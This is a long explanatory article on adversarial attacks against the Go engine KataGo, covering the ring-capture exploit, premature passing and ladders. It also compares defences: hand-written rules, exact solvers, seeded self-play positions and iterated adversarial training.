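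*Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* shows what a more complete account might look like. It examines how Leela Zero judges ladders, in particular how it detects a distant stone that would let the chased chain escape. The study traced this judgement to a small part of the network, including one channel that mattered far more than the rest. The signal appeared in that channel almost as early as possible, given that information can travel only one point per layer. Nobody has published a comparable trace of how a network judges the liberties or eyes of a ring.

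In early 2023, Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation that convolutional networks tend to learn a method that fails on rings and encounter too few rings to learn a better one. He allowed that the details could be wrong.

### What the hypothesis predicts about repairs

If the network can learn a better method but its training has not rewarded doing so enough, training on enough ring positions should lead it to learn one. Wu saw early signs of this. KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from ring positions, and within two months the network's predictions had shifted dramatically in many cases. He inferred that rings had previously been much rarer than that in its training.

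Other explanations besides double counting lead to the same prediction. If the network were relying on a rule that stones inside an unbroken ring are dead, training on games that contradict the rule should weaken it too. Success with seeding would therefore support the argument about rarity more than the argument about running totals. The double-counting hypothesis also gives a reason to try networks that don't pass information from neighbour to neighbour, although Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

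In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Wu describes examining about 22 successive networks after seeding began. They first learned the last steps of a capture, such as to keep filling the ring's liberties, and only later began to find the move that starts the sequence. Self-play would produce that order in any case, because a network can't evaluate a move correctly until it can evaluate the positions the move leads to. But Wu also found that progress varied a good deal with the shape of the ring and its surroundings. This suggests that the networks had not replaced a faulty way of counting with a correct one, since that should have improved their play on most rings together.

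By 2024 Wu was putting more weight on the variety of rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, he lists some ways they differ: their size, whether they have a large eye, a small one or none, whether the stones inside are alive, whether the ring is also in a capturing race with a group outside it, whether there is a ko, and whether there is another ring inside the first. These features combine into many different cases, and too little of what a network learns from ordinary capturing races carries over to them. He expects any one adversary to find one or two of these cases, more or less by chance, and to search no further once it wins.

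A network that had learned the seeded cases one by one could still lose to an attack that built a different kind of ring, so training on "enough ring positions" requires much more than it first appears to.

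## When is a hand-written rule enough?

If a network has to learn about rings case by case, programmers could instead write a rule for handling them into the engine's code. Hand-written code has already dealt with two other weaknesses of Go engines, premature passing and ladders.

### Premature passing

Wang and colleagues' first adversary took a corner, let KataGo have the rest of the board and scattered weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scored its corner, while KataGo got nothing for the empty points around the stray stones. Wang and colleagues report that the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network playing without search. Training it took about 20 days on a V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

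In another sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247, and played on and won the other three. After its last stone, it predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by 86. A neural network can learn to judge these positions. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, but its predictions of the final score were typically off by about two points, while KataGo's were off by more than 200.

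A little search was enough to protect KataGo. With 8 visits it still lost 88% of games to a version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly, but with 16 visits it lost only 8%, and with 32 the attack stopped working. The search only has to try a pass, answer it with another pass and count the score. The loss is two moves away, and the rules of the game determine the result without the network's evaluation.

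*Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the team banned early passes to force its next adversary to find a more interesting attack. After KataGo's search finishes, the added code sets the probability of passing to zero if any legal move remains outside KataGo's "pass-alive" territory. Territory is pass-alive, roughly, if the opponent could not capture the stones around it even with unlimited moves in a row. David Benson published an algorithm for finding such stones in 1976, so code can check this exactly. The code also bans moves inside KataGo's own pass-alive territory, because an engine that cannot pass could otherwise fill in its own eyes.

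The old adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo. That result covers only a fixed attack, but the rule also worked when the team trained a new adversary against patched engines. The new adversary found the ring attack, and the team checked that none of its wins came from passing. The rule also stopped some very crude attacks. Without it, a program that played random moves along the edge of the board won almost half its games as White against the 2022 network without search.

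### What the rule broke

The patched KataGo won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both used 2,048 visits, so the rule made it slightly weaker. The rule also makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which Wang and colleagues say frustrates human opponents.

The rule also created a new weakness in KataGo. In a seki, two enemy groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones, so both players should leave it alone. In one position that Wang and colleagues show, Black is ahead and should pass because the only unsettled area is a seki. The unpatched KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The rule prevents the patched version from passing, so it plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. The team discovered this when another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions repeatedly.

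A narrower rule would have avoided this loss. Code can score the current board, so the rule could forbid a pass only when the opponent could win by passing next and ending the game. Black could then have passed in the seki and won. A few visits of search perform the same check, which is why search fixed the problem without a rule.

KataGo's developers have also written code to handle passes. KataGo's release notes, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, describe a "crude hack" for a different fault. Sometimes the search tried an unlikely pass, and the opponent's pass in reply could stop the search from correcting a serious mistake by the network. The same release made the search distinguish between rules that require players to capture dead stones and rules that don't.

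### Was it a fault in KataGo or in the rules?

Many Go players thought the exploit proved nothing. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player wrote that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset or whichever it is". Every ruleset on that site has a step for removing dead stones, which would have made KataGo the winner of the games. The same player said an engine that captured every dead stone before passing would be no fun to play against.

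Some critics went further and said KataGo had trained under different rules from those used in the attack. One of the researchers answered them in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on LessWrong. KataGo trains under several rulesets, and its network receives the current one as an input. Its version of the Tromp-Taylor rules lets players leave some dead stones uncaptured, but only inside pass-alive territory, and KataGo's territory in these games wasn't pass-alive. A commenter who had called the attack a rules mismatch withdrew the claim after looking up the definition.

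Another commenter in that discussion objected, more convincingly, that positions like these may hardly ever arise in self-play, so the network had little chance to learn about them. Training the network on them would use capacity that could go towards ordinary play, or make it so wary of passing that it annoyed people, even though search already solves the problem.

KataGo did lose under rules it had trained on, but the loss mattered little to anyone using it with a normal amount of search. The problem also came up outside research. A former moderator of the Online-Go server recalls in the forum thread that a cheat found a way to make a bot pass too early and used it from several accounts. The moderator shut down the affected bots, and they were back within days after a fairly easy fix.

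Playing under different rules might also fix a fault that depends on the rules. That would not help with rings, because captured stones come off the board under every ruleset.

### Ladders

In a ladder, the defender's chain gains a liberty and loses it again at every step of the chase. The chain dies if it runs into the edge of the board or the attacker's stones. If it reaches another of the defender's stones, it escapes and leaves the attacker with a string of badly placed stones.

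Beginners learn to read ladders early, but Wang and colleagues report that engines misread them even with thousands of visits. Search can follow a ladder to its end, but it has to do so again in every variation where the ladder might matter.

Ordinary code reads ladders easily because they barely branch. Each player has one sensible move at each step, so a chase of 60 moves is a single sequence to check. If both players had three sensible choices each time, there would be about $3^{60}$ sequences, or more than $10^{28}$. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo's code marks the stones that a ladder would catch now, those it would have caught one and two turns earlier, and the moves that would catch something. The code leaves the choice of move to the network, which receives these marks along with the stones and learns how to use them.

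Wu writes in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that all KataGo networks get basic ladders right because of this code. The networks, especially the small ones, stayed weaker at related tactics. One is the ladder breaker, a move played elsewhere that also changes how the ladder ends. Another is playing out a failing ladder because the stones gained along the way capture something else, as the Korean professional Lee Sedol once did in a famous game. Wu says that even the large networks may have some trouble here, though seeded positions had helped.

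These gaps arise because the input correctly shows whether a ladder works in the current position, but not which move would change that. A player looking for a ladder breaker needs that move, and the search has to reach it before the code can check it. In positions like Lee's, the input may even mislead the network, because playing out a failing ladder is nearly always a bad idea.

### KataGo's other hand-written inputs

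The code works out more than ladders for the network. In the version that *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes, each point on the board has 18 yes-or-no inputs, nine of which concern liberties, ladders or pass-alive areas.

| Input | What the code works out |
| --- | --- |
| Liberties | Which stones belong to chains with one, two or three liberties |
| Ladders | Which stones a ladder catches, and which moves catch them |
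| Ko and superko | Which moves would illegally repeat a position |
| Pass-alive areas | Which areas each player keeps even without replying |
| Parity | Which final margins are likely, since they usually differ in steps of two points |

Wu measured the effect of this help by training a version for about two days with only the stones, the recent moves and the rules as input. He also removed two small rules that shorten the end of the game. This version finished 161 Elo points lower, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 72% of games. Without the extra help, KataGo needed roughly 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. The network can therefore learn most of Go without these inputs, but more slowly.

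An input can affect an engine's blind spots much more than its average strength, so average strength is a poor measure of them. Leela Zero receives no liberty counts and sometimes misses that a large group is about to be captured. Wang and colleagues say that the liberty input reduces this problem in KataGo.

### Why rings are harder

Premature passing and ladders suit hand-written rules because code can recognise the situation exactly, and someone can state either the right response or the information the network lacks. Both conditions are harder to meet for rings.

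A program can easily count a ring's liberties by visiting each stone once and listing the empty points next to it, skipping any already listed. A developer could extend KataGo's input from three liberties to any number with little effort. But KataGo loses rings even though its network already receives the exact count once a ring is down to three liberties. A longer count might therefore let it detect the danger earlier without improving its estimate of who is winning.

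Recognising the right rings is harder. Code can easily find a single chain that closes on itself, but the rule would have to ignore the small loops around eyes and include rings made of several chains, even some with a stone missing. Someone would have to set a minimum size for the ring and decide how loosely connected it can be.

Even with perfect recognition, the code would have to work out who wins the capturing race, and comparing total liberties isn't enough. Suppose a ring has four liberties of its own, the enemy group inside has three, and they share another four. The ring has more liberties in total, eight to seven, but neither side can capture the other, so the race ends in seki. Once the players have filled the liberties that aren't shared, any stone in a shared liberty brings both groups closer to capture, and with two left, whoever fills one first loses. If the ring also has a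 one-point eye, it wins, because its owner can safely fill the shared liberties while the eye remains as an extra liberty.

Textbook rules cover simple capturing races, but races in real games are complicated by protective moves, ko fights and eyes that look false but can count as real when the group forms a ring. A rule to capture the stones inside any large ring would be right in many of the adversary's games. It would also waste moves whenever the ring was already safe, and an attacker could learn to provoke those wasted moves.

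A more modest repair would mark large rings in the network's input and leave the network to evaluate them. No one seems to have tested this. The mark would make rings easier to recognise, but the network would still need enough ring positions in training to learn what it meant, and dangerous rings almost never come up in self-play, unlike ladders, which come up constantly. KataGo's superko input did not stop the network from giving away two stones, so a ring input might not be enough either.

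### How far exact solvers reach

Some programs can judge certain Go positions perfectly. Husna and Müller (2025) used one in *Analysing KATAGO* to test KataGo on endgame puzzles. The solver first finds the stones and territories that are certainly safe, which divide the rest of the board into small, independent areas. It then searches each area completely and calculates how much every move there is worth. If one move is at least as good as all the others by this measure, the solver plays it. Otherwise, it searches among the best candidates. It can solve puzzles that take more than 60 moves to play out.

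KataGo is weaker than the solver on these puzzles. Starting from winning positions in one set, KataGo with 500 visits kept the win against the solver in 90.8% of games. In 22 harder problems from a textbook, a strong network with 100 visits found a correct move about 74% of the time. Results improved with more search at first, then got worse as the limit rose towards 102,400 visits. In one problem, KataGo never found the only winning move, however long it searched.

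However, the solver works only on small boards or in endgames where safe stones already separate the remaining fights. Müller even redrew the textbook problems to make the separation clear. But when a ring is under attack, the large group that would divide the board may not be safe, and the fight inside the ring affects the fight outside it.

Other solvers search for a proof that a group lives or dies. To save work, they ignore the parts of the board that don't affect the proof. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, applied this method to seven problems from a well-known book by the professional Cho Chikun. The solvers' answers differed from the book's on two of them. But the solvers misjudged rare patterns, and they tended to make a group live as directly as possible where a human would have tried to keep more territory. Even a correct proof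 that a group can live doesn't show which move is best for the whole game.

Whole-game solving has not got far beyond tiny boards. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes the leading solver for a 7×7 variant in which White wins by making one safe group anywhere. The solver spreads the work over many computers and keeps training its network while it solves, and its published results cover 16 selected three-move openings. The adversary could build its rings only on boards of at least 12×12, much larger than the solver's 7×7 board.

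A solver might still help in the last few moves of a ring fight, when few liberties remain and the possible sequences are short. But by then it is often too late to save the ring, since KataGo's last chance to do so came, on average, several moves before the capture.

### Weaknesses that meet only half the test

Mirror Go is an old trick in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Code could detect this within a few moves. The right response is to break the symmetry with a move that is good for only one side, but that move depends on the position, so nobody can specify it in advance. Wang and colleagues do not consider mirror Go a consistent weakness, because an engine has most of the game to find such a move by chance.

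They also built a position by hand in which both conditions hold but a rule would still be worthless. Black's stones stand in separate columns around a large white group. Black wins by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them, and by connecting any other two when White plays elsewhere. KataGo loses this position as Black 40% of the time against a copy of itself. The winning strategy is easy to program, but the position would never arise in a real game, and the rule would not apply to any other position.

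Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a very complicated opening sequence named after a Chinese professional, arises in real games. Several of its variations require an unusual move that engines miss. Code can recognise the opening by its first few stones, but the correct replies branch into too many lines for a short rule to cover. KataGo's developers instead added a large collection of variations to its training.

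## Did adding hand-picked positions to self-play fix the weakness?

Wu had repaired other blind spots with hand-picked starting positions before he tried the method on rings. He chooses only where these games begin. Self-play then runs as usual, without anyone labeling the correct moves.

### Earlier repairs

Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from positions that would rarely arise otherwise. A poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* says Wu usually took these positions from professional games in which the human had found a better move than KataGo.

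Adding hand-picked positions worked well on Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Wu warns in the same thread that KataGo's small, old networks, which never trained on such positions, could be very bad at this opening. Tseng and colleagues trained an engine by KataGo's method but without the hand-picked positions. The professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early advantage and won. He agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, which the engine won. Two games are weak evidence, but early versions of KataGo had also misplayed this opening.

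Wu also seeded games with broken ladders, in which the chased chain escapes. Another poster in the thread says KataGo became noticeably better at reading broken ladders and no worse at ordinary ones.

Rings are harder to cover with hand-picked positions than the Flying Dagger. The Flying Dagger always begins with the same few stones in a corner, so a game that reaches it will look much like the training positions. A ring can form almost anywhere, in many sizes, with many different arrangements of stones inside and around it.

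### How the networks learned about rings

In December 2022 Wu hand-picked ring positions from games that the original adversary had played. In a message that Wang and colleagues reproduce, he says he spent hours adding contrasting versions of the same group. The versions differed in how many liberties they had, or how many of the eyes that look false but count as real on a ring. He included rings that live because a network trained only on doomed rings could learn that all rings die.

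At first, about 0.08% of self-play games (one in 1,250) started from these positions. Online players then found other kinds of ring, and Wu added positions with those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

Wu warned in RobertJasiek's thread that an attacker could probably still beat the newest network by making the loss inevitable many moves before the capture. The networks learned the last steps of a capture first, and they would need more rounds of training for that learning to "propagate backward" that far.

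Small gains in the policy head made a large difference. Over three successive networks, the policy head's probability for the correct move in one position rose from 2% to 7.8%. In another position, a network about 21 releases into the seeded training needed roughly 5,000 visits to find the right move, and the next release needed roughly 500. Wu explained that both networks rated the move as good after only a few visits to it. Most of the search took place before the engine first tried the move.

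The search formula shows why. For a move $a$ with no visits yet, the bonus is $c\,P(a)\sqrt{N}$, which grows with both the policy probability $P(a)$ and the total visits $N$. If the search tries the move once the bonus reaches some threshold $T$, the first visit comes at about

$$N \approx \left(\frac{T}{c\,P(a)}\right)^2$$

Tripling the policy probability therefore cuts the number of visits needed about ninefold. KataGo's real search has further terms, but in this simple version the probability has to rise by a factor of only 3.2 to cut the visits from 5,000 to 500.

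The value head learned more slowly, and for a while it made the opposite mistake, underrating safe rings. Wu built a set of test positions and posted the results in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*. In one subset the rings were safe, so the networks should have put the ring owner's chance of winning above 90%. Their estimates varied widely, and many fell sharply partway through the training. Wu thought the networks had "over-learned" that rings die, despite his contrasting examples, and hoped more training would correct it.

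### Attacks on the repaired networks

Adding the positions worked against the original adversary. That adversary had won all 50 test games against the last network from before the change, which searched with 200 visits. By May 2023 it won only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against KataGo without search, and none of 400 against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues found that three KataGo network designs improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data.

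The attackers then trained the adversary further against the seeded networks, and its win rate recovered. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. *Early adversarial training*, a page on their project site, notes that the ring had moved from the corner to the middle of one side. The adversary had adapted to its new opponent without becoming stronger in general, since its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

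Wang and colleagues stopped training because of a conference deadline. They guessed from the training curve that a win rate above 90% might take the equivalent of about 10,000 days on one V100 GPU, many times what they had used. They thought it plausible that much more seeded training would make KataGo take too much compute to exploit.

Tseng and colleagues tested this on networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained with seeded rings on 3.3 and 4.7 times as much data as the May 2023 network. Their first ring attack trained against one new KataGo release after another for several months. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that seeding left fewer ways to attack, so the adversary had to use a narrow one that still worked.

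Pelrine found this attack hard to copy and needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project site, describes how he finally won by making his decisive threat look like an ordinary move. The move threatened to cut off and capture some stones at the end of the ring, which was valuable in itself, but it also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo then had one more chance to save the ring but played elsewhere.

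The team told Wu about its attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to the training. By May the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, a faster decline than the original adversary's a year earlier.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a bigger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

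The table lists the successful attacks on seeded networks, including one that does not use rings. The compute share covers all of an adversary's training, including the training of the earlier adversary it started from. The last column counts only the new training.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate | Share of KataGo's training compute | New training, GPU-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
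| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 1,155 |
| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% | 1,697 |
| December 2023 | Ring with one inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Ring with one inner shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | Bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% | 293 |
| May 2024 | Bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | 293 |

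According to the paper's introduction, further training raised the original adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, higher than any ring attack in the table, using 8% as much compute as the defence. The introduction does not give KataGo's visit count. The 92% most likely belongs to the bigger-ring attack, which used 8.8% as much compute as the May 2024 network, while the other ring attacks used about 13%. The bigger-ring adversary won only 75% of its games at 4,096 visits, so KataGo was probably searching less when it lost 92%. If so, the 92% and the 56% are win rates for the same attack against different amounts of search.

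The attacks did not need more training as KataGo trained on more rings. The attack on the May 2024 network used about a quarter as much new training as the May 2023 attack and won more often. This counts against the hope that more seeding would soon make attacks impractical, but the comparison isn't clean because the May 2023 network had a different design and Tseng and colleagues had improved their training settings in the meantime. They also guess that the attack with one inner shape took so long because it had by chance settled on a structure that was hard to improve.

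The bigger-ring attack also worked on older networks. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%. The December network was therefore already weak to big rings, and the positions Wu added in February did not remove the weakness. Another adversary, trained only against an engine that Tseng and colleagues had repaired by a different method, won 36% against the December network at 4,096 visits.

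Adding hand-picked positions did make KataGo's search more effective against attacks. The 2022 network, searching with 10 million visits, lost 72% of its games to the original adversary. With about 150 times fewer visits (65,536), the May 2024 network lost 56% to the best known attack. It also remained superhuman in ordinary play.

Seeding also takes little compute. KataGo's training between December 2023 and May 2024 used about 8,000 GPU-days. If 0.3% of that went on rings, the repair used about 24 GPU-days, plus Wu's time, while the attack that beat it used 293. But the defender has to repeat this work for every new attack, and can't start until someone has found the attack.

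### The two-stone gift

The other attack on the December 2023 network makes KataGo give away two stones and doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues wanted more variety, so they started training from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it came to rely on rings.

The adversary first prepares a dead group that needs one more eye to live. KataGo has a single stone where that eye could form and adds a second stone beside it, which is the gift. The adversary captures both stones with one move. KataGo cannot immediately recapture the capturing stone, because that would leave one KataGo stone exactly where it stood before the gift, and superko forbids repeating the whole board position. If KataGo has a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer, it can play that first and then recapture, because the exchange changes the board. Otherwise, the adversary completes the second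 eye and the group lives.

In one game on the project site, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It offered its first gift at move 206, but accepting it would not yet have saved anything. The adversary's group at the top of the board got its first eye at move 263. KataGo gave away two stones there at move 344, and the group had its second eye three moves later. KataGo was still ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost.

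The attack won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, and its win rate fell sharply once KataGo had more than about 1,024. The adversary searched with 600 visits, but it also won at least 13% of games without any search. A player that weak could not do that by playing ordinary Go, so searching slightly more than KataGo does not explain all of the adversary's wins.

More search defeats the gift attack because the punishment comes only a few moves after the gift. For the attack to work, KataGo has to examine the gift enough to choose it, but stop before reaching the capture, the forbidden recapture and the second eye. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will probably play one of them instead. If there are none, it expects the adversary to accept the gift and is more likely to search far enough to find the problem. Pelrine could make the attack work when KataGo had one visit, but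 failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. Ring attacks don't need this balance, because the mistake that loses the ring can come many moves before the capture, and the attacker benefits the less KataGo searches around the ring.

Wu found that older networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the seeded rings probably had not caused the fault. But the adversary had learned to set up the gift against one particular network, and it won no games against the 2022 network, even at 4 visits. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

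### A patch, or general learning?

Seeding looks like a patch because Wu had to choose new positions after each attack. It also looks like one because the known ring attack became less effective but a slightly different one succeeded. Pelrine thinks the differences between ring attacks hardly matter to a person, since anyone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all.

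But the network generalised beyond Wu's positions. The original adversary starts from an empty board and plays different games each time. To beat it 94% of the time without search, the May 2023 network had to judge thousands of positions that nobody had added to its training. Wu also saw the estimates for many positions rise and fall together in his tests, which he took as a possible sign that the network was revising a few broad concepts.

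A forum member asked Wu whether such repairs were case-by-case patches or a rethinking of the whole process. Wu offered several arguments and said they supported different conclusions. One was an analogy with a human amateur who studies problems on a new idea, then plays several hundred games in which it never comes up. When it does come up, in an unfamiliar shape, the player may miss it. Wu asked whether that would show that humans can't rethink globally either, and have to build up patches until they recognise every case.

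The analogy explains why learning from so few examples is slow, but it doesn't explain the later attacks, because someone who understands why a ring can die doesn't need a new lesson for a bigger ring. Wu's better argument is that the network evaluates every position afresh and retains nothing from its analysis a moment earlier. He compares it to a professional whose memory is wiped every half second. A human defender can notice the ring, count its liberties and keep the danger in mind for the next fifty moves. KataGo has to detect the danger immediately in every position, so it may need far more examples to become as reliable.

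Both sides can also be right because they are measuring different things. Suppose a network correctly judges 95% of the ring positions it has never seen. By any ordinary test, it has learned something general. But an adversary trained to find the other 5% will still win most of its games if it can reliably steer play into them. A high win rate for the attacker is therefore compatible with good average learning. It shows that an attacker can deliberately build rings the network misjudges, but not how common those rings are.

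To measure that, someone could leave one family of rings, such as very large ones, out of the seeded positions and then test the network on a random sample of them. If it did nearly as well on those as on the families it had trained on, the learning would be general in the ordinary sense, even if an adversary could still find exceptions. Wu's test positions come closest to this, but in his posts he doesn't separate rings that resemble the training examples from rings that don't. The evidence about the worst cases is firmer, because after 17 months of seeding, KataGo was still beatable at every amount of search that Tseng and colleagues tried.

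### Newer networks and the Shin match

The May 2024 network was the latest of its size at the time, but KataGo had already begun to release larger and stronger convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues left those out because their attack software would have needed more engineering to run them. There is no known published attack on the larger networks. Ju and colleagues used the original adversary in October 2024, but they were testing their own networks. Wu has had more than two years since May 2024 to add positions, and KataGo has moved on to transformers, so the 56% may be a poor guide to the current engine.

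Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo in July 2026 doesn't fill this gap. He had a two-stone handicap and won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points. 凤凰网 reports that he started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning, and that KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin avoided fights and took secure territory, as he had said beforehand he would.

Shin Jin-seo played the Flying Dagger in the second game, but apparently not because he expected KataGo to get it wrong. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, explains that the long sequence settles a large part of the board early, which leaves KataGo less room to catch up.

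A ring attacker falls far behind and then wins with one huge capture. Shin instead protected a lead and won by small margins, and neither report mentions a captured ring.

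## Does training against a fresh attacker in repeated rounds work better?

Seeding required someone to find each attack and Wu to choose starting positions that covered it. Tseng and colleagues automated both jobs with iterated adversarial training. This takes more games than training from well-chosen positions, but it could repair a weakness that no Go player knew how to describe.

### The procedure

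1. The victim starts as the 2022 KataGo network, from before Wu added ring positions. The adversary starts as the original ring adversary.
2. The victim trains further. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the other 82% against itself. The researchers stop when its win rate against the adversary levels off. They then pick the saved version with the highest win rate, preferring one whose neighbours in the run also did well.
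3. The adversary trains against a frozen copy of that victim, which starts with little search and gets more as the adversary improves. The researchers stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its compute budget.
4. The new adversary becomes the opponent in step 2, and the next round begins. After nine rounds, the ninth adversary serves as a test, so no victim trains against it.

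The 18% came from preliminary experiments in which the team mixed self-play data with data from games against the original adversary in ten different proportions. When self-play supplied 80% of the data or less, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go. When it supplied 95% or more, the network was slower to learn to beat the adversary. The team settled on 90%. A self-play game provides about twice as much data for the policy head, because the network trains on both players' moves instead of only its own. With 82 self-play games in every hundred, the share of self-play data is therefore

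$$\frac{2 \times 82}{2 \times 82 + 18} \approx 0.90$$

### What the victims learned

Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when it had 256 visits. It also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round.

The victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even against opponents that play terrible Go. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and Tseng and colleagues trained for another 47 GPU-days in the hope of a perfect score. In the ninth round, it stayed at around 97% throughout when the victim had 300 visits. With only 8 visits, it rose from 49% to 74%, so the network was still improving in ways that didn't show at 300 visits.

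The ninth adversary then won 59% of its games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536, though it had never faced a victim with more than 512 visits in training. It also beat the victims from all the earlier rounds, even at 4,096 visits. So the fault it exploited had probably been there since the first rounds, and training against eight other ring attacks had not removed it.

Three of the earlier victims had looked safer, because the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against them once they had 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues doubt that these victims were more robust than the ninth, because the ninth adversary beat them too. They think the three earlier adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

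### How the attacks changed

All nine adversaries won by capturing rings, but they built the rings differently. The table also lists the compute for each round and the most search the victim used while the adversary trained against it.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Victim's most visits during attack training | What changed in the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | A small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
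| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | A very large group inside a larger ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | A smaller, less regular ring, closer to the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | A small inside group, which the victim cuts off from the adversary's territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | The same method with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Little change |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | An inside group with one to three kos |
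| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Usually one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | A diamond of four stones inside a slightly smaller ring |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | | |

In most of the attacks, the adversary places its inside group early and lets the victim take the territory around it. In rounds 4 to 6, it instead claimed territory of its own, with the future inside group at the edge, and let the victim invade. The invading stones cut the group off and closed the ring around it.

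As with the attacks on the seeded networks, these differences hardly matter to a human defender. In the ninth attack, which is close to the simplest possible version, the victim surrounds a diamond of four stones with a square. By then the victim had trained against large inside groups, small ones, living ones and ones with kos, but it still misjudged the diamond. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the victims learned does not carry over smoothly from one variation to the next.

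### Attacks from outside the rounds

Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the ninth victim alone, because the ninth adversary had developed from all the earlier ones, whereas an outside attacker would have only the finished engine to practise on.

The first started from the same early version of the original adversary as the two-stone gift attack, but it learned to use rings. The team calls it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its stones in atari, meaning the victim could capture them on the next move. It lures the victim into building a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap one point wide. The shape is normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the two empty points in the gap, the owner can connect the pairs by playing on the other.

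The adversary surrounds the ring until it has almost no liberties, then plays into one of the joints. The victim connects, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved it by capturing one of the stones in atari instead. In one game, the victim made its first bamboo joint at move 24 and had a large ring by move 102. The adversary spent more than a hundred moves enclosing the ring. The victim connected at move 222 and lost the ring on the next move.

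This adversary won 81% of its games when the victim had 512 visits, but only 4% when it had 4,096. Training the adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim. Like the gift adversary, it won some games without searching (13% at 512 victim visits).

The second adversary started from the original adversary and trained for another 211 GPU-days. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It begins each game by passing several times, so the team calls it the stalling adversary. When it passes as Black, the victim could win at once by passing too, because White starts with extra points to make up for moving second, but a KataGo setting prevents this. The attack no longer works as Black with the setting off, but Tseng and colleagues think that training with it off would have produced a different ring attack.

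The repeated rounds gave real protection when the victim searched deeply. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, while neither new adversary won more than 5% against the ninth victim. Extra search helped this victim a fair amount against both new adversaries, but it helped little against the ninth adversary, which kept winning as the search grew.

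Two attacks failed at 4,096 visits, but this is also only weak evidence that an outsider could not find a better one. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari adversary had stopped improving when the team ended its training, but more training might have led to a similar breakthrough.

Tseng and colleagues could not explain what makes an attack keep working against deep search. Of the six adversaries they trained against victims using at most 512 visits, only three still won often at 65,536 visits. Starting from an adversary that already beat a deep-searching engine seemed to help, but the stalling adversary started that way and still failed. Starting from a good Go player did not help in the one case they tried, where the adversary began as a copy of the 2022 KataGo network and made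 no progress against that network in 50 million training steps.

### Compared with seeding

The ninth victim seems harder to attack than the networks that Wu repaired with seeded positions. The bigger-ring attack on the May 2024 network won about 15 percentage points more often than the ninth adversary at both 4,096 and 65,536 visits, and it needed less than a third as much new training as the ninth adversary did in its last round.

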